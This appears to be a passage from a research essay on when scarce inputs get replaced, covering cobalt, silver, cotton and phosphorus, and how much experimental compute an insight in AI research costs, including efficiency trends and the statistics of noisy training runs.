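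### Cobalt in batteries

Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, with a cathode (positive electrode) made of lithium cobalt oxide. Battery makers have since replaced most of the cobalt with nickel and manganese. In the common high-nickel cathodes, cobalt makes up only about 10% of the non-lithium metal, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). These cathodes still need some cobalt, so the substitution has only eroded the bottleneck.

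Lithium iron phosphate batteries need no cobalt. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas described the compound as a cathode material in 1997, about two decades before cobalt's price roughly quadrupled between 2016 and 2018. The main drawback is weight, since the latest iron-phosphate cells store up to 205 watt-hours per kilogram, against 265 for cells with nickel and cobalt, and so weigh about 29% more for the same capacity. Engineers offset some of the extra weight by packing cells directly into the battery without separate modules. Iron phosphate's share of the electric vehicle market rose from less than a fifth in 2020 to over 55% in 2025.

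Cobalt's price was only one reason for the switch. In 2025 iron-phosphate packs were on average more than 40% cheaper per unit of energy than packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt. This is partly because many iron-phosphate packs go into stationary storage, where weight matters less, and partly because Chinese manufacturers compete so hard that many suppliers of the cathode material lose money.

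The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplies almost two-thirds of the world's cobalt, banned cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The price of cobalt doubled over the year, yet average battery prices fell by 8%. The IEA attributes cobalt's small effect on battery prices both to batteries that use little of it and to those that use none, so erosion and removal each helped. Outside China, removal has gone much less far, and almost 80% of electric vehicle batteries still contain nickel and usually some cobalt.

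The next constraint is partly political, because China makes nearly all iron-phosphate cathode material. In October 2025 it announced wider export controls on battery materials and technology, then paused them for a year. The other constraint is lithium. Its price more than doubled in the year to early 2026, but reserves look sufficient for now. By IEA figures, they are about two and a half times the demand expected between 2026 and 2040 in a scenario with very rapid electrification.

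Sodium-ion batteries would remove the need for lithium as well, but the world can make only about 1% as many of them as lithium-ion batteries. They would take an average SUV up to 350 kilometres on a charge, compared with 400 to 600 for lithium-ion, and they struggle to compete at current lithium prices.

### Silver in solar panels

Thin lines of silver collect the current from most solar cells. Manufacturers have steadily made these lines finer, which the industry calls thrifting. Solar panels used about 82 million ounces of silver in 2020 and 197 million in 2024, according to *Solar silver thrifting not enough to curb demand*, an article on Mining.com. Annual installations grew faster, from about 140 to 600 gigawatts, which implies that silver use fell from roughly 0.018 to 0.010 grams per watt.

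Then silver became much more expensive. pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026) reports that the price averaged just over $40 an ounce in 2025, 42% more than the year before, and rose further in early 2026. At $80 an ounce, 0.010 grams of silver per watt costs about 2.6 cents, compared with 0.9 cents at the average 2024 price. If cells still needed as much silver as in 2020, it would cost 4.7 cents per watt. Using less silver has therefore removed almost half of the incentive to replace it altogether.

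The remaining incentive to replace silver is strong, and the obvious replacement is copper, which conducts electricity nearly as well and costs far less. Solar demand for silver fell by 6% in 2025, to 186.6 million ounces, and the industry's World Silver Survey forecasts a further 19% fall in 2026, to about 151 million. Panel installations are likely to keep rising, so silver use per watt must be falling even faster.

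Sources disagree about how much of this fall is due to copper. The Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* credits both thrifting and substitution. GoldSilver, a bullion dealer, attributes the whole reduction to thrifting and expects copper to reach mass adoption in the dominant type of cell only between 2028 and 2030. GoldSilver has an interest in strong demand for silver, but the technical obstacle it cites is real. Copper corrodes more easily than silver and can damage silicon if it seeps into the cell, and buyers expect panels to last for decades. The published totals do not separate the two causes, so the safest reading is that the silver bottleneck is still mostly eroding and that removal has begun in some designs.

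If copper contacts prove reliable enough to replace silver ones, copper supply will not limit solar panel production. The solar industry used about 6,000 tonnes of silver in 2024, while mines produce more than 20 million tonnes of copper a year. The present constraint is the time it takes to show that copper contacts last.

### Britain's cotton shortage

In 1860 the southern United States supplied 77% of the raw cotton that British mills imported, and India 17%. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the northern navy blockaded the southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) uses patents, company records and prices to trace how inventors responded.

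The main alternative was Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres and seeds that were harder to remove. Mills already knew how to spin it, but their machines wasted a lot of it. Hanlon compared patents for three kinds of machine that remove seeds and dirt with patents for 19 other spinning technologies. During the war, patents for the cleaning machines roughly tripled relative to the others. They peaked in 1863, only two years after the war began. The machine maker Dobson & Barlow, which had apparently made no cotton gins (machines that remove the seeds) before the war, went through four designs in about four years.

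The new machines seem to have reduced the waste from Indian cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills lost 22% of its weight in 1862 and 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–68, while the loss on other cotton, mostly American, stayed at about 10%. So inventors improved the substitute and did little to make the scarce input go further. Acemoglu's theory predicts this when two inputs can easily replace each other, because research then shifts toward the abundant one. The economist Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated the elasticity of substitution between American and Indian cotton at 1.96, though Hanlon considers the available estimates too imprecise to test the theory.

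Prices also fit this account. India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74% in 1862, which should have made Indian cotton cheaper relative to American cotton. Its relative price fell at first but returned to its pre-war level in 1863. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but they attracted little invention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. Hanlon acknowledges that mills and machine makers may simply have learned from working with Indian cotton, which would produce much the same pattern without a deliberate search.

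The inventions reduced Britain's dependence on one supplier, but its mills still needed cotton. The change was also temporary, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its pre-war level. Relying on India had made fibre quality a constraint, and American cotton was available again.

### Phosphorus, which nothing replaces

Phosphorus, which crops need as well as nitrogen, is a fertiliser input that people have not managed to replace. In the 19th century, farmers got it from bones, manure and phosphate rock. Around the middle of that century, the German chemist Justus von Liebig was already warning of fertiliser shortages and urging cities to return their sewage to the fields. People have since found better ways to recycle phosphorus and waste less of it, but most new supply still comes from rock, and Morocco and Western Sahara hold about two-thirds of known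 reserves.

No invention is likely to change this, because every living cell uses phosphorus in its DNA. A tonne of wheat contains roughly 3.5 kilograms of phosphorus, so a tonne of phosphorus can go into at most about 290 tonnes of wheat before someone has to recycle it. Wheat needs nitrogen just as strictly, but chemists could find a new source of nitrogen because the air holds a practically unlimited stock. They could not do the same for phosphorus, because the air contains almost none.

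### What made replacement possible?

| Input | Trigger | Was the alternative known before? | Time taken | Next constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | Feared exhaustion, then the blockade of Germany | Yes, in the laboratory, but not the process that won | 15 years to the first ammonia plant, 30 to over half of supply | Energy, mainly natural gas |
| Cobalt in batteries | High prices and competition on cost | Yes, since 1997 | 28 years to over half of electric vehicle batteries | Chinese supply chains and lithium |
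| Silver in solar cells | High prices | Yes | Not complete | Reliability of copper contacts |
| American cotton | Civil War blockade | Yes, but of poor quality | About 2 years to the peak of invention | Quality of Indian cotton |
| Mined phosphorus | Long-standing fear of shortage | No | Not replaced | Phosphate rock itself |

A scarce input can be replaced only if there is another way to provide the same service. In the four cases with an alternative, someone had at least shown that one was possible before the shortage became severe. Inventors mostly had to make it cheaper or more reliable, which is work that high prices can fund. The cases are much weaker evidence that scarcity can lead people to an alternative nobody has yet imagined. AI research would likewise need a way to make progress without large experiments.

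The alternative's own inputs also have to be plentiful. Suppose output is the smallest of aX, bC and eE, where E is a third input such as energy and e is the output each unit of E supports. If C allows 100 units of output, E allows 150 and X allows 1,000, removing C raises output by only half, because E then becomes the bottleneck. The gain may be smaller if the new process needs more E than the old one, as synthetic ammonia needs more energy than mined nitrate. Replacing nitrate helped so much because the supply of fossil energy was vast compared with what ammonia plants needed.

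Scarcity must also last long enough for the savings to cover the cost of the change. A new plant that costs $100 million and saves $20 million a year while the old input is expensive takes five years to pay for itself, before interest. An investor therefore has to judge how long the shortage is likely to last. In 1862 many people in Britain thought that cotton from the American South might become permanently more expensive without slavery, so machine makers had a reason to invest even though the war lasted only four years. The replacement survives the return of the old input only if it has become competitive by then, as synthetic nitrogen had but Indian cotton in British mills had not.

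Investors face a further risk, because switching itself makes the old input cheaper. Every solar manufacturer that adopts copper reduces demand for silver, which lowers its price for manufacturers that have not switched. Some may therefore wait for others to go first. Governments can overcome this problem in a war, when they care more about supply than cost.

### How often does it happen?

These cases show that removal is possible, but not how common it is. Historians write about the Haber process because it succeeded, and few people remember failed searches. Some successes can also go unrecorded, because an input that people replaced before it became scarce leaves no crisis to write about. Silver and lithium are useful cases here because their outcomes are still open.

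A fairer test would list the inputs that people worried about at some date and follow all of them. Crookes's address provides a very short list: Chilean nitrate, guano, wheat land and British coal, whose exhaustion the economist William Stanley Jevons had predicted. Chilean nitrate had already largely replaced guano, the bird droppings that Peru exported until its deposits ran down. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, after moving to gas, nuclear and wind power. But wheat still needs land, although an acre now yields about four times the 1898 world average.

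Three of the four inputs stopped being necessary, but only if they are defined narrowly. Defined broadly, as fixed nitrogen, energy and land, all three are still necessary. Four inputs from one speech are far too few to estimate a success rate. The list also favours inputs that someone already had an idea of how to replace, since Crookes dwelt on nitrate partly because he had a remedy to propose.

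## How much compute does an insight in AI research cost, and how fast has that fallen?

No AI company has found a way to do research without experiments, so compute is still a necessary input. Researchers have many ideas for training better models, but they can rarely tell from theory which ones will work, so they train models to find out. The bottleneck has eroded if they now need less experimental compute for each idea that works.

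### What does experimental compute buy?

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to a model's design will help it learn faster. She first tries the change on a small model to see whether it works at all. Then she compares models with and without it, and tunes settings such as the learning rate, because the best settings for the old design may not suit the new one. If the change still looks good, she repeats the comparison on larger models before her company risks it in an expensive final run.

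Companies spend far more on this kind of work than on final runs. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about 90% of it went to work other than the final training of released models. The total is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, Josh You assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost of the run between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the total even at the high end.

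The pattern is similar at other developers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies to estimate that final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 82% of the chip-hours, compared with about half for an earlier and simpler family. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own experiments. In pretraining, where a model learns from a large body of text, experiments used about twice as much compute as the final runs. In the next stage, where the developers tried many mixtures of training data, experiments used 39 times as much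 as the final runs.

At OpenAI and the two Chinese companies, the remainder includes compute for generating artificial training data and for training models that were never released, as well as for experiments. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of actual computation is lower than their share of spending. The OpenAI estimate may also be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

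### What is compute per insight?

The experimental compute behind one confirmed improvement is the product of three quantities:

compute per insight = compute per run × runs per test × tests per confirmed improvement

Suppose a run takes 50 chip-hours, a proper test of an idea takes 20 runs, and one idea in 10 works. Each improvement then takes 10,000 chip-hours. If better methods cut the compute per run to a third, the total falls to about 3,300. But if researchers have by then used up the easy ideas and only one in 30 works, the total is back at 10,000.

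No company or research group publishes figures for compute per insight over time. Researchers have instead measured algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. This measure covers only the compute per run, and only for runs that aim at a fixed level of capability. If researchers have to test their ideas on ever more capable models, the compute per run can rise while algorithmic efficiency improves.

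### How fast has the compute for a fixed result fallen?

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a common yardstick for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues say that this progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Other comparisons with GPT-2 show slower progress. In a January 2026 note reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy reported that he could beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests for about $73, some 600 times less than the original $43,000. But much of that saving came from cheaper hardware. The blog post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of computing power fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves a gain of about 55-fold from better methods, or 1.8-fold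 a year.

The post uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. With model size and data held constant, the compute required fell about 1.6-fold a year. Including better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year, though the data contribution depends on guesses about how OpenAI trained the original GPT-2.

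The standard estimate for language models in general comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a set performance in pretraining halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. They first put the uncertainty range for the halving time at 5 to 14 months, then widened it to 2 to 22 months in the published version. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected, more fundamentally, that their statistical model assumes all developers use equally good methods at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, true progress could be up to nine times slower.

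Estimates are higher when they include post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models that match a capability others have already reached.

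| What the estimate covers | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Small GPT-2-style model, same size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Cost of matching GPT-2, without hardware gains, 2019–2026 | 1.8-fold |
| Small GPT-2-style model, with better use of data | 2.2-fold |
| Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining in general, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| All of training, including post-training | about 10-fold (2 to 50) |
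| Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The highest estimates are a poor guide to how much compute new insights take. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and such estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Nobody can use this shortcut to discover something that no existing model does. At the low end, Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, improvements to learning algorithms since 2018 amount to perhaps 10-fold in total. A fall of 2- to 3-fold a year for pretraining is a reasonable but imprecise reading of the evidence.

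### Do small experiments get cheaper as fast as large training runs?

Researchers run most of their early tests on small models, so efficiency gains that appear only in large models do not reduce the compute those tests need. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these gains from those that also appear in small models.

They first replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a 2-fold difference. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, but the gains overlapped, and the components together achieved only 7.9-fold.

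They then trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss = 1.9 + A × T^(−α)

T is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get rid of, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both have to reach the same loss, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

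T^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = T^0.28

where T is now the compute that the LSTM needs. Every tenfold increase in T therefore makes the advantage 1.9 times as large. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer needs about 14 times less compute than an LSTM trained with 10^17 operations, but about 340 times less than one trained with 10^22. The switch from one set of rules for dividing compute between model size and data to a better one also helped large models more.

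Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved less than 100-fold in total at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At the scale of the leading models of 2023, it improved 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. (Cunningham and colleagues quote the paper's frontier figure as 2.5-fold a year.) The frontier figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest LSTM experiments used only about 10^17 operations. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the frontier total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or roughly 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

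If these results are right, the compute per run for small experiments has fallen more slowly than the headline estimates suggest. The results also mean that measured efficiency can improve without any new insight, because a Transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM of equal performance grows as developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of one modern type would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency measured against LSTMs, and nothing measured against ordinary Transformers.

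Testing an idea also takes runs at more than one scale, because an idea with a modest benefit in a small model may be very valuable in a large one, and the reverse happens too. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The need for larger runs limits how much compute researchers can save by experimenting on small models.

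### Has each published innovation needed less compute?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute an insight in AI research takes. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the training runs for the original paper, including comparison runs.

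Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. They were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so checking that the results were equally good didn't require training a full model. Among the rest, compute per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The experiments for the Transformer in 2017 took about 4 × 10^19 operations, and those for FlashAttention, a faster way of running part of the Transformer, took more than 15 times as many in 2022.

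So the compute used to develop a published innovation has grown about as fast as the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. This does not prove that insights now require more compute, because researchers with more chips may simply run more and larger experiments. Barnett finds that the papers with the most hardware also used the most operations. Half of the innovations took less compute than training GPT-2, which suggests that researchers with few chips can still develop many ideas. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, at 4- to 5-fold a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation became smaller relative to the models that eventually used it.

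Barnett's data cover compute per run and runs per test, but only for ideas that worked. He could not count the later work of confirming an innovation at larger scale, and most of the innovations that companies keep secret are also missing. Total compute per insight has risen faster than his figures show if researchers now try more ideas for each success, but it has risen more slowly or even fallen if they have become better at choosing ideas.

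The speedrun does not fill this gap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement in the contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That is close to a price per insight, but it excludes compute. METR also noted in an earlier analysis of the contest that the records include only the ideas that worked, so they cannot show how many tests an improvement takes.

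### Why did research compute rise while each fixed result got cheaper?

AI companies have used better methods mainly to train more capable models, not to train the same models with less compute. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security says that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, even though the amount needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

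How efficiency gains affect the compute needed per experiment depends on how researchers choose the size of their test runs. Suppose training efficiency triples every year and the compute used in the largest training run quadruples. After a year, a laboratory that tests its ideas on models of fixed capability needs a third as much compute per run. A second laboratory, which gives each test run 1% of the largest run's compute, needs four times as much. It benefits from the same efficiency gains but uses them to test ideas on more capable models.

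Cheaper runs also make more ideas worth testing, much as energy savings can lead people to use more energy. Meanwhile, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so research compute may have grown at a different rate.

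As with the energy used to make aluminium, a rising total does not show that attempts to save compute have failed. It also does not show that compute is no longer scarce. Experimental compute's share of research costs would be a better measure of how tight the bottleneck is. Cunningham and colleagues list this share among the most important numbers that AI companies could publish but do not. The 90% figure for OpenAI is a share of research compute alone, while research costs also include salaries.

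The period is also a poor guide to what researchers would do if compute were really scarce. Computing power per dollar improved by about 30% a year, and the leading companies could buy several times more compute each year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that favour large models because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. This applies to compute Acemoglu's argument that invention can be directed towards using the abundant input. If it is correct, the slow progress at small scale partly reflects a lack of effort, and researchers could speed it up if they had to. But Gundlach and colleagues' results are equally consistent with small-scale savings being hard to find.

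### Has chip scarcity induced compute-saving research?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which looks like a natural test of induced innovation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* says that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and credits the controls with new training methods that use compute very efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting around the limits on their hardware. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek OCR* (2025) cites a researcher who has worked in both countries and says that American laboratories have plenty of chips and concentrate on scaling up, while Chinese ones try to get the most out of each chip.

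This is what induced innovation would look like, but there are other explanations. American companies also work hard to reduce the compute their models need; an article in The Wire China cites smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the same article, DeepSeek bought a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips before the restrictions began. The scarcity was also milder than one would expect from the rules. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which examines Tencent in detail, finds that major Chinese firms were still obtaining restricted chips.

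Chinese companies may also need less compute because they can learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own model. A company that copies what already works can skip many failed experiments, whether or not chips are scarce. The evidence is mixed. MiniMax puts a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

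The Wire China article also argues that if a lack of compute led to better innovation, poorly funded start-ups would be ahead of the companies with the most chips. This objection is weak because induced innovation concerns the direction of research, not how much it achieves overall. The article's stronger point is that scarcity leaves less compute for experiments, so Chinese researchers may have more reason to look for savings but fewer chances to find them.

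To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare compute-saving research with other AI research, as Hanlon did with patents during the cotton shortage. Nobody appears to have done this. Chinese firms on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, have produced fewer and weaker patents than comparable firms, which suggests restrictions can reduce innovation as a whole. But the list restricts much more than chips, and patent counts don't show whether the remaining research shifted towards saving compute.

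Even clear proof that compute scarcity made training more efficient would cover only the compute used per training run. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to also run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier, which would reduce the compute needed per insight without showing up in measures of algorithmic efficiency. Checking whether this has happened in China would require the companies' own records of their experiments, including the failures.

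## What sets the least compute an insight can cost?

Chemists can calculate the least electricity that an aluminium smelter needs, but nobody can calculate the least compute that an insight in AI research needs, because nobody can list all the ways of finding one. Researchers can still estimate how many experiments it takes to be sure of a result, how large those experiments have to be, and whether any part of the work is hard to do with less compute.

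### How many runs does it take to tell a gain from luck?

Two training runs of the same method end with slightly different results, because each starts from different random settings and reads its data in a different order. A researcher who compares one run of a new method with one run of the old can't tell whether the better result came from the method or from luck, so she has to average over several runs. How many she needs depends on s, the standard deviation between runs of the same method, and on d, the gain she wants to detect:

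runs of each method ≈ 16s²/d²

This standard statistical rule follows in four steps.

1. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/n.
2. If she wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, she can accept only differences larger than 1.96 standard deviations.
3. If she also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the gain has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold.
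4. The gain d therefore has to equal 2.8 × √(2s²/n), and solving for n gives 15.7s²/d².

The number of runs needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) several times on the same data. For some datasets, the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy on most test tasks. With that much noise, detecting a gain of 2 points takes 16 runs of each method, 1 point takes 64, and half a point takes 256.

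Noise therefore matters more as large gains run out. If progress comes as ten gains of 1% instead of one gain of 10%, each small gain takes 100 times as many runs to confirm, and all ten take 1,000 times as many. The NanoGPT speedrun has reached this stage. METR found that no record since early 2025 has improved the time by more than 8%, and two leading contributors described records that improved it by between 0.3% and 3.1% each.

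Researchers can do a lot to reduce the noise, however, for example by choosing a better measure. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models gave clearer signals when researchers scored the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, not just whether it answered correctly. On two programming tests, this raised the share of correct predictions about larger models from little better than guessing to about 80%, but it did not help on two mathematics tests.

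Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, show how much the measure can matter. They had AI agents write recipes for selecting training data, and tested the recipes on models with 125 million parameters. One recipe beat random selection on CORE, an average score over 22 tasks, but by the rule above it would take about 13 runs of each to confirm a lead of that size. Another beat random selection on bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That lead was tiny but so consistent that one or two runs would do. (Both figures are rough, because they rely on a spread measured over three runs.)

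Pairing the runs also reduces the number needed. If the old and new methods start from the same random settings and read their data in the same order, some of the random variation is common to both and cancels out when their results are compared. With a correlation of r between paired results, the number of runs of each method falls to 16(1 − r)s²/d². A correlation of 0.75 reduces 64 runs of each method to 16. Pairing works less well when the two models differ in design, because their starting settings no longer correspond.

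Researchers can also test several changes in the same runs. If they switch each of ten changes on in a random half of the runs, every run provides evidence about all ten. The ten gains of 1% then take about 100 times as many runs as the single gain of 10%, rather than 1,000 times. But this works well only if the gains add up, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from the Transformer's components overlapped heavily. A simpler way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early, which *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports made an automated search up to 2.4 times as efficient.

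Noise sets the minimum number of runs needed to detect a given gain with a given measure, but each run can get smaller, so noise doesn't set a minimum amount of compute.

### Can small runs stand in for large ones?

Tom Davidson argues in a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks that a fixed supply of compute can support a growing number of experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at any given level of capability. Each improvement in algorithms therefore loosens the bottleneck.

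Davidson considers the objection that researchers may need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. If each one takes 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms become.

He replies that the past decade contradicts the objection. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training runs have grown 4- to 5-fold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. At those rates, the number of possible runs at any fixed fraction of the largest run's size falls by about a quarter every year.

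The reply shows that progress does not depend on the number of near-frontier runs alone, but it is weaker evidence about a future with fixed hardware than Davidson suggests. Near-frontier runs became far larger over the same decade. In the last few years of that decade, the leading companies' staff also grew two- to threefold a year, so more researchers may have made up for fewer runs. Part of the measured progress also came from scale, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. That progress would stop if training runs stopped growing.

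Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing. This limit would be weaker if a long shortage of compute led developers to look for methods that suit small training runs.

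Davidson's other reply is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute. DataDecide tested this directly for one kind of decision, the choice of training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

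Runs of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Each run used about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. With the probability-based measures, 0.01% of the compute was enough for more than 80% accuracy on several widely used tests. Other tests were much harder to predict. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions became useful only when the runs were almost full size.

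Removing the remaining errors took a lot of compute, because accuracy rose only with the logarithm of compute. Some were due to noise, and more runs would fix those. Others arose because one dataset was better for small models and another for large ones, which small runs at one size can't reveal, however many there are. In principle, researchers could predict these reversals by fitting a curve to results at several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so, and none beat ranking the datasets at one small size.

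Some apparent effects of scale come from mistakes in the design of the small experiment. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far a model adjusts at each step, could reverse the ranking of two datasets at the same model size. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so a small test at one fixed rate may favour a dataset that does worse once developers tune the rate for their large model.

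The remedy was to train the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. With very small steps, the result depends mostly on whether the training data push the model in a useful direction. With larger steps, it also depends on the curvature of the loss, which differs between datasets. The lower rate raised the rank correlation between models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters to above 0.95 across 23 datasets. A small change in procedure thus allowed small runs to replace much larger ones, though the method applies to choosing data and not to new model designs.

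The AutoData recipes worked less well when Meng and colleagues used them to train larger models. The table gives each recipe's lead over random selection in bits per byte, where a positive number means better prediction.

| Model size (parameters) | Recipe tuned for bits per byte | Recipe tuned for CORE |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million (used in the search) | +0.0009 | −0.0045 |
| 286 million | +0.0004 | +0.0003 |
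| 537 million | +0.0004 | +0.0015 |
| 897 million | −0.0003 | +0.0012 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.0010 | −0.0009 |

The first recipe lost its lead before the models were ten times larger. Anyone who judged the second recipe by bits per byte at the smallest size would have rejected it, although it did better than random selection at the next three sizes. Both recipes had higher average CORE scores than random selection at 1.3 billion parameters (0.265 and 0.273, against 0.261), but the differences are within the spread between runs.

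Some insights from small runs carry over to the largest models. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came out of the speedrun, where models have only 124 million parameters. METR notes that developers later used it for the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But small runs can't yet show reliably which ideas will work at scale, so a laboratory that relies on them still needs some large runs to check the ideas that did best.

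### What if one part of the work cannot get cheaper?

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a task with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole task, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. As A₂ grows without limit, 1/A₂ approaches zero, but A never exceeds A₁.

Suppose confirmation at large scale takes 5% of the compute behind an insight, and better methods cut the compute for everything else 60-fold. The total falls to 5% + 95%/60, or 6.6% of what it was, a 15-fold reduction. Even if everything else took no compute, the total could fall only 20-fold. Amdahl's law in computer science uses the same arithmetic to show how much a program can speed up when only part of it runs faster.

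The result depends heavily on the share of compute that resists savings, which no AI company publishes. If confirmation took 1% of the compute, the same improvement in the rest would cut the total 38-fold, and further progress could cut it at most 100-fold. If confirmation took 20%, the total would fall less than 5-fold, however much the rest improved.

The 5% limit holds only as long as confirmation takes the same amount of compute, so it is better understood as a temporary limit than as a physical floor. In the first example, confirmation accounts for 76% of the compute that remains after the 60-fold improvement, so researchers would have a strong reason to work on it next. If they cut the compute it needs to a third, the total saving would double to 31-fold. They might, for example, confirm ten ideas in a single large run, although if the run went badly they would not know which idea was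 responsible.

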